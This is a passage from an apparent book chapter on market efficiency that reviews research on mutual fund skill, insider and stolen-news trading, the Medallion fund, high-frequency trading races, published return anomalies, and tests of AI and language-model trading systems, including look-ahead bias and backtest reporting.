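| Share of funds with a lower score | Score from luck alone | Actual score after fees | Actual score before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50% | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
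| 90% | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95% | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99% | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the actual scores were lower at almost every rank than luck alone would produce if every manager had just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. A fund that did better than 90% of the others typically beat its benchmark by more than 3.3% a year for as long as it was in the sample, but in about 92% of the simulations, the fund at that rank had a better score. Only the top 3% or so did as well as luck would predict. Fama and French think this group mixes some skilled managers with lucky ones, and they expected a portfolio of its funds to do about as well in future as cheap index funds.

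Before fees, the best funds did better than luck would predict and the worst did worse, so managers differed in skill. The results are consistent with about a sixth of managers being able to beat the benchmark by more than 1.25% a year before fees, and about 2% by more than 2.5%. These returns are measured after trading costs, so a manager whose good ideas earn just enough to cover those costs appears to have no skill.

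Skill of this size is almost impossible to prove for any one manager. The funds' records averaged 112 months, and the standard error of a fund's abnormal return averaged about 3.4% a year. A manager who truly beat the benchmark by 1.25% a year would therefore need a record of more than 250 years before the estimate was likely to reach twice its standard error. So even if few managers have convincing records, many may still have skill.

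Harvey and Liu (2022), in a paper also called *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, criticized the simulation method because drawing months at random can leave a fund with too few of them. In their example, a fund with 23 months of returns could end up with anywhere from 11 to about 42 months. Very short records often produce extreme scores by chance, so the method overstates the effect of luck and can miss funds whose true abnormal returns are large.

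An earlier method, by Kosowski and colleagues in 2006, has the opposite fault and often finds skill where there is none. When Harvey and Liu corrected Fama and French's method, the evidence of skill fell between the two original results. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) reports that even before fees, 95% of managers of British share funds did no better than luck when tested with the method of Kosowski and colleagues, and none did better when tested with Fama and French's.

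### How a manager can beat the market while clients don't

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) argued that clients' returns are a poor measure of a manager's skill. In their model, a manager's ideas work best on small sums, because large trades move prices and good opportunities run out. Investors judge managers by their past returns and move money into any fund they expect to beat the benchmark after fees. As the fund grows, its returns fall until new clients can no longer expect to beat the benchmark.

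Suppose a manager can beat the market by nearly 5% a year with a very small fund, but her advantage shrinks by one percentage point for every $100 million she manages. She charges 1% a year.

| Fund size | Gain over the market before fees | Clients' gain after fees | Manager's fees | Money made from other traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4% | 3% | $1 million | $4 million |
| $200 million | 3% | 2% | $2 million | $6 million |
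| $400 million | 1% | 0% | $4 million | $4 million |

While the fund is small, its clients do very well, which attracts more of them. At $400 million, they would do just as well in a free index fund, and money stops flowing in. The manager still beats the market every year and takes $4 million from other traders, but she keeps all of it. (She could do better still by trading actively with $250 million and putting the rest in the index. The fund would then grow to $625 million and pay her $6.25 million.)

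In this example, prices are inefficient relative to the manager, although the fund's record after fees looks like an unskilled manager's. Similarly, last year's best funds may fail to repeat their success because new money has used up their advantage. S&P's figures on repeat winners are what we would expect if the winners had been lucky, but also if they were skilled and investors noticed.

Berk and Green chose values for their model that roughly matched how long funds survive and how strongly money follows good returns. With these values, about 80% of managers could earn more than their fees on the first dollar they managed, and the average manager could beat the benchmark by 6.5% on that dollar. But these estimates assume that investors judge managers sensibly. If people chase good returns without understanding how much of them is luck, we can infer little about skill from where they put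 their money. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that Berk and Green mishandle changes in a fund's size that come from its own investment returns.

Fama and French object that the model predicts zero abnormal returns after fees, while they found negative ones for most funds. They also argue that if active investors as a group only match the market before costs, they can't all beat it.

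### Measuring skill in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, answered the point about arithmetic by noting that active investors include private individuals as well as funds. Funds as a group can gain if individuals lose, as individuals in Taiwan did to institutions. Even passive investors have to trade when they put money in or take it out, and may lose a little to better-informed traders each time.

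They also proposed measuring skill by multiplying a fund's percentage gain over its benchmark, before fees, by the amount of money it manages. By percentage return, a manager who beats the benchmark by 10% with $1 million looks ten times as skilled as one who beats it by 1% with $10 billion, but the first manager's fund gains $100,000 over its benchmark and the second's gains $100 million.

Their main example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, he beat the benchmark by 2% a month with about $40 million. In his last five, he beat it by 0.2% a month with a fund that grew to more than $10 billion. In dollars, his gain over the benchmark rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million. The fall in his percentage gain, taken alone, might suggest that his early success was luck.

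By this measure, the average fund made about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years. Luck can't easily explain this persistence. A large fund with no skill might gain or lose large sums by chance, but its past gains wouldn't predict its future ones. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that better funds attracted more money and collected more in fees, as Berk and Green's model predicts.

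However, the average depends on the benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen compared active funds with the index funds that the investment company Vanguard offered at the time, after Vanguard's fees. A fund therefore gets credit for giving clients a diversified portfolio, even if its manager can't pick shares. A 2013 draft put the average at about $2 million a year, with about half coming from diversification and half from choosing investments and timing purchases.

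Berk and van Binsbergen had a good reason to avoid Fama and French's benchmarks. Investors in 1984 couldn't buy an index fund of value shares, and researchers had not yet identified some of the patterns behind those benchmarks. A manager who bought such shares early may have noticed something most investors had missed, but the gain looks ordinary when measured against a benchmark built later. The two studies thus compare managers with different observers. Fama and French's passive investor can use strategies that became well known later, while Berk and van Binsbergen's can use only what investors could buy at the time. In the 2013 draft, active funds' clients did about as well as Vanguard's, neither gaining nor losing a significant amount.

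Both studies cover only managers who sell their services to the public. A manager with good ideas but little money benefits from having clients, but a trader with enough money to exploit an opportunity fully would gain nothing by sharing it. The traders with the most reliable methods may therefore be missing from mutual fund data, as the Medallion fund is, which is closed to outside investors.

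## Trading records of insiders, quantitative funds and fast traders

Trades by directors and senior managers are a useful first test of whether better information beats market prices, because these insiders almost certainly have it. They see their company's sales and plans before the public does. American law forbids them to trade on important private information, but they may buy and sell their company's shares at other times if they report the trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

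### What company insiders earn

*Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003) covers 558,229 trades that officers and directors reported between January 1975 and May 1996. Jeng and colleagues imagined a fund that copied every insider purchase at that day's closing price and held the shares for six months. They chose six months because insiders who buy and sell within that time must give any profit to the company. The reports don't show how long insiders kept their shares.

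The imaginary fund earned 26.3% a year, compared with 15.6% for the market. About a third of the difference came from the kinds of shares insiders bought, such as small-company and value shares. The rest was an abnormal return of between 0.52% and 0.68% a month, depending on the model of normal returns. The average purchase was worth $30,700, so an insider gained about $1,100 on it over six months.

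The shares that insiders sold did no worse than similar shares, so insiders seem to behave mostly like noise traders when they sell. Companies often pay their managers partly in shares, and managers sell them to raise cash or spread their risks, whatever they think of the price.

About half of the abnormal return on purchases came within a month, before most of the trades became public. Over the next five months, the shares beat similar ones by only 0.29% to 0.48% a month, and then the advantage disappeared. An outsider who copied the purchases after a month could therefore have gained about 1.5% to 2.4%, before trading costs of perhaps 1%. The price was inefficient relative to the insiders when they bought, but there was little left to gain by the time other people could read about the purchase.

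These profits cost other investors very little, because insiders' purchases made up only 0.03% of all trading. Jeng and colleagues estimated an expected loss of about 10 cents for someone selling $10,000 of shares.

The reports can't show whether the insiders used unpublished facts or understood the business better than the market. Top executives presumably know the most, but their purchases didn't earn significantly more than those of other insiders. The figures may understate the value of private knowledge, since the law discourages insiders from trading on the most valuable facts, and anyone who does so illegally has a reason not to report the trades.

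### Trading on stolen earnings reports

People who trade on stolen news have no reason to avoid the most valuable facts. American companies publish their earnings through newswires, which receive the text several hours before release. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the three largest newswires and sold the unpublished announcements to traders. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, used the case to study how private information gets into prices.

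Most of the traders were relatives or acquaintances of members of the ring, and they often used ordinary personal brokerage accounts. They usually traded in the afternoon, before the market closed and the companies published their results. On 17 October 2013, for example, they bought shares in Align Technology, which makes dental braces, at no more than $46. The shares closed at $57.98 the next day, at least 26% higher. On 23 April 2013, they bet against Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, when its shares were above $82. The shares closed at $64.60 the next day.

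The SEC (2015) charged 32 people over the scheme and alleged total profits of more than $100 million. In one case, a newswire received a company's profit warning 36 minutes before releasing it. According to the SEC, the traders began selling the shares short ten minutes after the warning arrived, and made $511,000.

The ring had more useful news than the finance students in Elm Wealth's experiment, who had the next day's front page and barely broke even. An earnings announcement gives exact figures, which the traders could compare with analysts' published forecasts to work out how surprised investors would be. They could also choose among hundreds of announcements. Akey and colleagues found that the traders preferred large companies that many analysts followed and whose shares were cheap to trade. They were also more likely to trade when an announcement's figures and wording were both favourable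 or both unfavourable.

The hackers gained and lost access to each newswire at different times, so Akey and colleagues could compare announcements the ring could read with those it couldn't, whether or not it traded on them. This avoids a common weakness of insider trading research, where researchers see only the trades that led to prosecution.

In a sample of about 44,000 announcements, share prices reacted about 15% less overnight to news that the hackers had been able to read before publication. If an announcement would normally have moved a price by $10, the price had already moved about $1.50 by the time the company published. This average includes many announcements on which the ring didn't trade. For the events the SEC identified, the figure was as high as 50%, although these may have been the easiest cases to prove.

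Market makers also charged more for trading on afternoons when the ring had access, but not in the mornings, before it usually had the news. As in Kyle's model, they could apparently tell from the orders that somebody knew something, without knowing what it was. Kyle's insider can hide by trading slowly, but the ring had only a few hours.

By the end of such an afternoon, the ring's trades had moved the price, but it was usually still far from the level it would reach once the news was out. The price was therefore still inefficient relative to the ring. As far as anyone can tell, it was efficient relative to private investors who used the same brokers but hadn't seen the announcement.

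*Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2023) describes a group that stole earnings reports from two firms that file documents with the SEC for other companies. Between January 2018 and September 2020, the group traded around more than 2,000 earnings announcements, over 97% of them from clients of the two hacked firms. It made close to $100 million on an investment of about $9 million. Over the same period, the same group lost close to $10 million on trades unrelated to earnings.

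The group presumably had the same trading skill in both kinds of trade, so the stolen reports are the obvious explanation for the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the other trades may have been in different assets or held for different periods. But the losses are no evidence that the group could have beaten the market without the reports.

### Bets on secrets in prediction markets

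Prediction markets offer contracts on events that a few people may know about or even control. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a public blockchain records every trade, so anyone can follow an account's bets without knowing who owns it.

In the early hours of 10 October 2025, the price of a contract on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado winning the Nobel Peace Prize rose from under 4 cents on the dollar to over 70. The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced later that morning that she had won. Most people could not have predicted the rise, but anyone who saw it could infer that somebody probably knew the result, just as the uninformed participants in Plott and Sunder's experiments learned from prices.

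On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An account opened the month before had bet a little over $30,000 that he would be out of office by the end of January, and it made more than $400,000.

A winning long shot is weak evidence of inside information. If a hundred accounts each bet on a different, unrelated event with a 7% chance of happening, about seven would win, and nobody would write about the other ninety-three. A win is harder to explain as luck when a new account bets heavily on one subject shortly before a secret military operation. Even then, the trading record can't establish what the account's owner knew. Investigators have to connect the account to a person and the person to the secret. Israeli prosecutors claimed to have done this in February 2026, when they charged an army reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets on military operations,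 allegedly placed using classified information.

### The Medallion fund

The best-known case of traders who seem to beat the market through better analysis is the Medallion fund. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, and it trades by computer according to statistical patterns. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman published its yearly returns in a 2019 book about Simons. The finance professor Bradford Cornell then analysed them in a short paper called *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*

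*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports Cornell's finding that Medallion's returns before fees averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and were never negative for a full year. At those returns, $100 would have grown to about $399 million, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. An investor who knew at the start of every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have turned the same $100 into only $331,288.

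Nobody could have turned $100 into $399 million this way, because Medallion pays out its profits and charges very high fees. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* gives an average return after fees of 39.9% a year for 1989–2022, while the blog Of Dollars and Data gives 37% for 1988–2021, and 62% before fees. The periods differ by only a year or two, so most of the gap between the after-fee figures probably comes from using different kinds of average. A fund that gains 80% one year and nothing the next has an average return of 40%, but its investors' money has grown at only 34% a year. Similarly, Cornell's 66% average corresponds to steady growth of about 63% a year. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports growth of 35% to 40% a year after fees, which fits the lower figure.

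The return before fees better measures whether prices are inefficient relative to the people running the fund, because the fees go to their firm and the fund has been closed to outside money since 1993.

#### Could it be luck?

Medallion's lack of losing years is less impressive than it sounds, because people single it out from thousands of investment funds for having done best. If every fund had a 75% chance of avoiding a loss in any one year, about one in 7,500 would go 31 years without one.

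Luck is a much harder explanation to accept for returns this large, earned over so many trades. According to Zuckerman, Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, some for up to a week or two. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. A trader with no skill who made 10,000 independent even bets would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Over a million such bets, the same trader would almost never be right more than 50.15% of the time. Mercer's figure is second-hand, and real trades are not fully independent, but Medallion has made millions of them.

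An advantage this small is worth having only because the fund can use it so often. By Kelly's formula, a gambler who is right on 50.75% of even bets can increase his wealth by about 0.011% per bet, so doubling it takes around 6,200 bets, or more than a century at one bet a week.

Borrowed money also raised the fund's returns. Zuckerman considers cheap, plentiful borrowing an overlooked part of the explanation, and thinks lenders offered it because the fund's results were so steady. Borrowing magnifies both profits and losses, so it can't produce steady gains from a method that doesn't work, but it does mean that the 66% return overstates how wrong the prices were.

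Some of Medallion's profit may come from sources other than wrong prices. A hedge fund consultant quoted by Whyte thought the fund should be compared with high-frequency trading firms, which depend more on technology than on capital. Such firms earn part of their income by being ready to trade when others are in a hurry. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who commented on Cornell's paper, suspects the fund also has unusually low trading costs. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes because the firm keeps its methods secret.

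Luck is thus a poor explanation for Medallion's record, but the objection that people notice only winners still limits what we can infer from it. One fund's record can show that prices were inefficient relative to that fund without showing how many others could have done the same. Whyte writes that other quantitative funds have tried and failed to match Medallion.

#### Why it stays small

Medallion stayed at around $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, even though it gained more than 29% after fees every year. If investors had left their money in, $10 billion would have grown to about $99 billion. Harvey attributes the fund's steady size to discipline, because a fund that applies the same strategies to more money usually becomes less profitable.

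The successful manager in Berk and Green's model runs into the same problem, which Renaissance avoided by turning clients away. Medallion still made over $7 billion in 2018, a 76% gain on $10 billion. That is more than two thousand times what the average mutual fund in Berk and van Binsbergen's study made in a year.

Renaissance also runs funds that outsiders can invest in, and these use different strategies. In 2018, two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2%. Cornell considered their results good but ordinary. If Renaissance can't repeat Medallion's success in them, its advantage is probably limited to a few small, short-lived pricing errors. Prices may be close to efficient, even relative to Renaissance, for the far larger amount of money invested for months or years.

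### Races that last millionths of a second

Traders can also profit from public, easily interpreted information if they react to it first. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when the price of a related futures contract jumps, so that the share is now worth £10.01. He will try to cancel his offer before other firms can buy from him. If another firm's order reaches the exchange before his cancellation, that firm buys the share for a penny less than it is worth.

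Ordinary trading records show only the winner of such a race. For their 2022 paper *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the messages traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. These included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could also see who lost and by how much.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen. Races made up around a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

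The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that races across the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year in total. This is equivalent to a tax of about 50 cents on every $10,000 traded. The worldwide estimate is rough because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's.

The firms in a race all have the same information, and none needs a complex model to see that £10.00 is too low. For a few millionths of a second, the price is inefficient relative to the handful of firms that can act on it, and then it is efficient again relative to everybody. An information set therefore has to include when the observer receives each item as well as what the item contains.

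Firms' profit is also less than the $5 billion, because they spend heavily on faster cables, radio links and computers, and most of the benefit disappears when their rivals do the same. Grossman and Stiglitz thought that informed traders must earn a reward. In these races, the reward goes to traders who pay to be informed slightly earlier, and society gains very little from having the price corrected a few millionths of a second sooner.

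### What happens when a pattern is published

Unlike Renaissance's staff, who keep their methods secret, academics publish theirs. If more people learn about a pattern in returns from published research and trade on it, the pattern should fade and prices should become efficient relative to more observers.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They collected 97 characteristics of companies that published studies had found to predict share returns, such as being cheap relative to accounting value. For each one, they measured the return from buying the shares that the study favoured and selling short the ones it didn't, and compared three periods:

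- the years covered by the original study;
- the years between the end of that study's data and its publication;
- the years after publication.

Compared with the original data, average returns were 26% lower in the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would thus have earned about 7.4% in the second period and 4.2% in the third.

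The second period helps to separate two explanations. Patterns that arose by chance in the old data should disappear as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone publishes them, and so should the patterns left by Martin and Nagel's investors. McLean and Pontiff therefore treated 26% as the most that such illusions could explain, and attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns from the research. The division is approximate because academics circulate drafts for years, and some traders will have read them.

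The patterns that survived best involved shares that are risky or expensive to trade. This is what one would expect if informed investors were correcting prices, because they stop when the cost of trading exceeds the gain. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* reports that traders have eliminated two well-known calendar patterns, the tendency of shares to rise in January and to fall on Mondays.

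In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 patterns in 39 countries and found that the United States was the only country where the returns from trading on them reliably fell after they were published. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so knowing about a pattern can't be enough to remove it. Some investors must also have the money and the means to trade on it, including by selling short, and in many countries this is harder or more expensive than in the United States.

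In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023), Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov estimated how much an investor could have kept from trading on 204 patterns. After they allowed for trading costs, the effect of publication and the cheaper, faster trading of recent decades, the average pattern earned about 0.04% a month, or roughly 0.5% a year. Someone who has read the research can still predict returns slightly better than someone who relies on the price alone, but will make almost no money from it.

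## AI systems tested against market prices

Most AI systems that trade use public information, such as prices, company reports and news. They resemble the analyst in the drug example, who used only published data but interpreted it better than the market did. If such a system can reliably earn an abnormal return, prices are inefficient relative to it. The usual test is to run the system on old prices, but the system may already contain information about what happened next.

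### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecaster on the past with knowledge that was not available at the time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are especially prone to it because they learn from enormous amounts of text. If a model's training text runs to the end of 2025, it includes articles about how shares performed in 2022. If someone then gives the model a headline from March 2022 and asks whether to buy, it may answer well by reasoning about the headline or by recalling the outcome, and *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that the two are hard to tell apart. The risk is high for share returns because many public sources report them.

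*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested how much OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could recall by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where random guesses would score 0 and a perfect ranking would score 1. For moves after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the correlation was only 0.25.

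A test's data can also give the system information from the future. Suppose a company announces good earnings at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. A researcher who matches news to prices by date alone will let the system buy at the 16:00 price, before anyone had the news. Wang tested a simple rule on prices from 2026 that bought after good earnings headlines and sold short after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price.

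Even the choice of shares can bring later information into a test. Wang's tests used 56 companies that are large in 2026, and nobody in January 2020 knew which companies would still be large by then. An investor with equal amounts in all 56 would have earned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 earned 17.2%.

Researchers have only partial remedies for recall. They can hide company names and dates, but this has had mixed results, and a model may still recognise an episode from the details. They can also limit tests to events after the training cutoff, but this leaves little data. Wang's runs lasted about a year each, and the standard error of a system's abnormal return was typically 7.2% a year. A system that truly beat the market by 2% a year would need a record of about 52 years before its estimated abnormal return was likely to reach twice its standard error.

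A third remedy is to use old versions of a model. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025 to score the prospects of about 7,000 American shares. A version's training text can't include returns from after its cutoff. Higher scores still tended to precede better company results and higher share returns, even after Lehner and Lopez-Lira controlled for standard measures of how expensive the shares were. This suggests that prices did not fully reflect the public text. But companies usually release a model months after its training cutoff, so a trader using it could have earned only the returns after its release. The joint hypothesis problem also applies, because shares with higher scores might have been riskier.

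### What published backtests leave out

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of trading with language models. Most are backtests, which calculate what a trading strategy would have earned on past prices. The paper examines whether each study reported enough for a reader to believe its results, covering the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets and settings, trading costs, and the range of market conditions.

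The models' memory, meaning what they might already have known, was among the worst-reported details. Of the 16 studies to which the question applied, 11 disclosed nothing about it, and none covered every model and period it tested. No study gave a complete account of the timing of its information, its choice of assets or its trading costs. The paper gives both four and six as the number of studies that tested more than one kind of market. Eight of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates had no continuous test lasting a full year.

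Some tests have used information that was not available when the test period began. FinCon, a system in which several language models work together, traded only shares with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, a rule nobody could have applied at the start of the test. Another study justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests covered 2023. The risk setting for FinMem, an earlier system, was chosen because it had earned the most during the test itself.

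Choosing the best version of a system after testing several can make luck look like skill. Suppose a researcher tests twelve versions, combining four prompts with three kinds of memory, and none of them can predict anything. With a standard error of 7.2% a year, the best of twelve independent versions would still appear to beat the market by about 12% a year on average. Versions that trade the same shares on the same days aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but nobody can calculate it unless the researcher reports every version tried.

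Trading costs also matter. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce TradingAgents, a well-known system, on five shares over one year. Costs reduced its Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, from 0.43 to 0.22. In *Agentic Trading*, a larger survey, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) counted 80 studies that tested an AI system's trades in a market or a simulation. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs, and 50 reported using test data from a later period than the training data.

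Xu and colleagues chose their 18 studies to cover the main types of system, so their counts don't describe the whole field. When a study is poorly reported, readers can't tell whether its system could predict prices or already had the answers, though the result may still be correct.

### An AI analyst sent back to 1990

The backtest with the most striking result avoids the memory problem because it doesn't depend on a language model that has read about the future. Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh built an "AI analyst" and calculated how much it would have added to the returns of about 3,300 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, describes how it worked:

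1. The researchers gave it market data from 1980 to 1990, with 170 variables that any fund manager could have obtained, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of company filings. It learned how these related to later share returns.
2. Each quarter, it sorted shares into ten groups by how well it expected them to do.
3. It looked at the shares a fund actually held and replaced some that it expected to do badly with similar ones that it expected to do better. If a share looked especially bad, it sold the share and put the money in an index fund.
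4. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the result and reset the portfolio to the fund's real holdings.

The predictions came from a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) reports that the researchers retrained the model every year on data up to that point, so the forecasts for 1995 used no data from 1996.

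The real managers beat their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst added another $17.1 million, and it did better than 93% of managers over the lives of their funds. The researchers didn't believe this at first and spent a year looking for a mistake, but found none. The model mostly used simple variables, such as a company's size and trading volume, though the researchers had expected it to rely on sophisticated ones.

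For most funds, the improvement involved removing risky holdings. McKenna (2025) reports in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager that crushed 93%* that the model put an average of 42% into index funds when the researchers let it choose the whole portfolio. Improving a fund this way still takes some ability to predict, because swapping randomly chosen shares for an index fund would gain nothing on average.

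The managers had access to the same data, but random forests in their modern form date from 2001, and a manager in 1990 didn't know which variables researchers would later find useful. Choosing the method and the variables with hindsight is a mild form of look-ahead bias, and yearly retraining doesn't remove it. Timmermann and Granger's definition counts only the models and search methods of the time, so the market could have been efficient relative to the managers in 1990 even if the AI analyst would have beaten it easily.

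DeHaan and his colleagues interpret the $17.1 million a quarter that managers missed as a minimum estimate of what it cost to process the public data before modern AI. They argue that a firm could have done the same work by hiring enough analysts, and that managers would have done so if it had cost less than they stood to gain. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about the price of information, applied to information that anyone can download. But the interpretation depends on managers having known roughly what they were missing. If they had no idea the data contained so much, the figure reflects their mistake and is weak evidence of the cost of processing.

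The simulation also gave the tool to one fund at a time. For 1,000 funds to each gain $17.1 million a quarter, they would have had to take about $68 billion a year from other investors, and their orders would have moved prices long before their gains reached that total. DeHaan told McKenna that the study was a thought experiment and that "the game changes" once everybody uses the technology. Noh said much the same to Walsh.

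### Funds that already use AI

NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who used the strategy descriptions of 7,896 American hedge funds to identify those that relied on AI for predictions. The performance data run from 2005 to 2024.

Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about 0.5% a month more than other hedge funds. In later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their advantage too. Over the whole period, AI funds also beat other funds run by the same firm by about 0.35% a month, so the advantage probably came from the strategies rather than from better firms being more likely to use AI.

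One explanation is that competitors learned the same methods and prices became efficient relative to those methods, as happened with many published patterns. But AI funds seem to have used different signals, since their returns had an average correlation of only 0.02 with one another, compared with 0.12 among other funds in the same category. For this explanation to hold, many signals would have had to fade together. AI funds were also compared with other hedge funds, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether they beat the market.

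### Replaying the news minute by minute

Wang's main experiment tested language models as traders and was designed to prevent them from using future news. It covered three periods in the American stock market: most of 2026, when prices rose; 2022, when they fell; and 2020, which included the Covid crash and the recovery. Each system began with $100,000 in imaginary money and could hold up to ten of 56 stocks. After every fifth trading day, it received price data and headlines published before the market closed, then placed orders that were filled at the next day's opening price, with realistic costs.

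Wang tested six models in 91 runs, from a small free model by Meta to mid-sized commercial ones by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He ran each period with real names and again with disguised names and dates. To check for leaks of later data, he replaced all the prices and headlines after a certain day with random ones and confirmed that the model's inputs before that day stayed the same.

In 2026, no model averaged a return above 8.1% in the disguised runs, while the S&P 500 fund earned 12.1%. In 2022, all six models lost less than the fund, but only because they kept much of their portfolios in cash. They timed the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69% of their portfolios in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

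Wang then separated the part of each return that came from holding the market or a common style of share, such as recent winners, from the part that came from picking shares. Traders call exposure to the market "beta" and the return from picking shares "alpha", hence the paper's title. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, positive or negative.

That alone is weak evidence, because a one-year run would need an abnormal return of roughly 14% to be significant. The average over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these systems as a group almost certainly didn't have a useful edge. An individual model could still have one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had abnormal returns of 1.8%, −0.5% and 3.6% a year in its three disguised runs, but three runs are far too few to tell whether that was luck.

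The individual trades give a much larger sample. Over the 9,101 purchases and sales, the average trade lost 0.10% relative to the S&P 500 fund in the next five trading days, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang also compared each trade with trades in randomly chosen shares from the same industry on the same day. A system with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the models ranked at the 54th. This comparison also removes most of the advantage of trading shares in companies now known to have done well.

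The five models that traded actively were more likely to buy shares with favourable headlines, but favourable headlines had almost no relation to the next week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines, or gave two of the models headlines about the wrong company, their results didn't get measurably worse. Most of the price change from an evening earnings report had happened by the time the models could trade the next morning.

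Wang did find that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headline tone were slightly but significantly related to the next day's returns. But the highest-rated shares changed so quickly that a trader following the ratings would have replaced 82% of them every day, and a cost of only 0.027% per purchase or sale would have cancelled the gain. Prices were therefore slightly inefficient relative to the model, but not enough for a trader to profit after ordinary trading costs.

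All six models had training cutoffs after 2022, so remembering what happened could have helped them in two of the three periods. That makes their failure in those periods more convincing than a success would have been. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall much of what happened in 2022, but for some reason it didn't use this knowledge, and its forecasts were no better when it was given the real company names.

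The result is limited to large American companies, which attract more analysts than almost any others, and to models that could act only once a week and were not among the most powerful available. There might be more opportunities to profit from smaller companies or faster trading, although Wang found no measurable profit for someone who traded an hour after a headline.

### Two fleets in live markets

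An AI system tested in a live market can't see future information, but nobody can rerun the same market with a different model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) partly makes up for this by studying thousands of language-model traders. The research group behind the paper ran two platforms where these traders followed settings and instructions from their users.

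The first platform ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and one model, Qwen3-235B, traded twelve memecoins for all of them. Memecoins are tokens based on jokes or internet trends, and they have no earnings on which to base a valuation. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its starting balance.

Fees explain much of this. Each exchange of one token for another cost 2.3%, so an account that exchanged its whole balance about 30 times would have lost half of it even if no price had moved. Using the same model probably hurt the accounts too. On 1 March, 1,544 accounts bought the same token within an hour, and traders who buy at the same time raise the price for one another. The median also doesn't describe users as a group, who withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Larger accounts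 may have lost less, or left more of their money untraded.

The second platform is a better test of prediction because its fees were much lower. From June to August 2026, users created more than 500 traders for Hyperliquid, an exchange for contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets. Most accounts held $10,000 of imaginary money but traded at live prices, and a few users risked real money. Up to 26 July, the traders lost $217,000 in total, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulated conditions were more favorable than real ones, because the traders could trade any amount at the current price and avoided some of the usual charges for holding these contracts.

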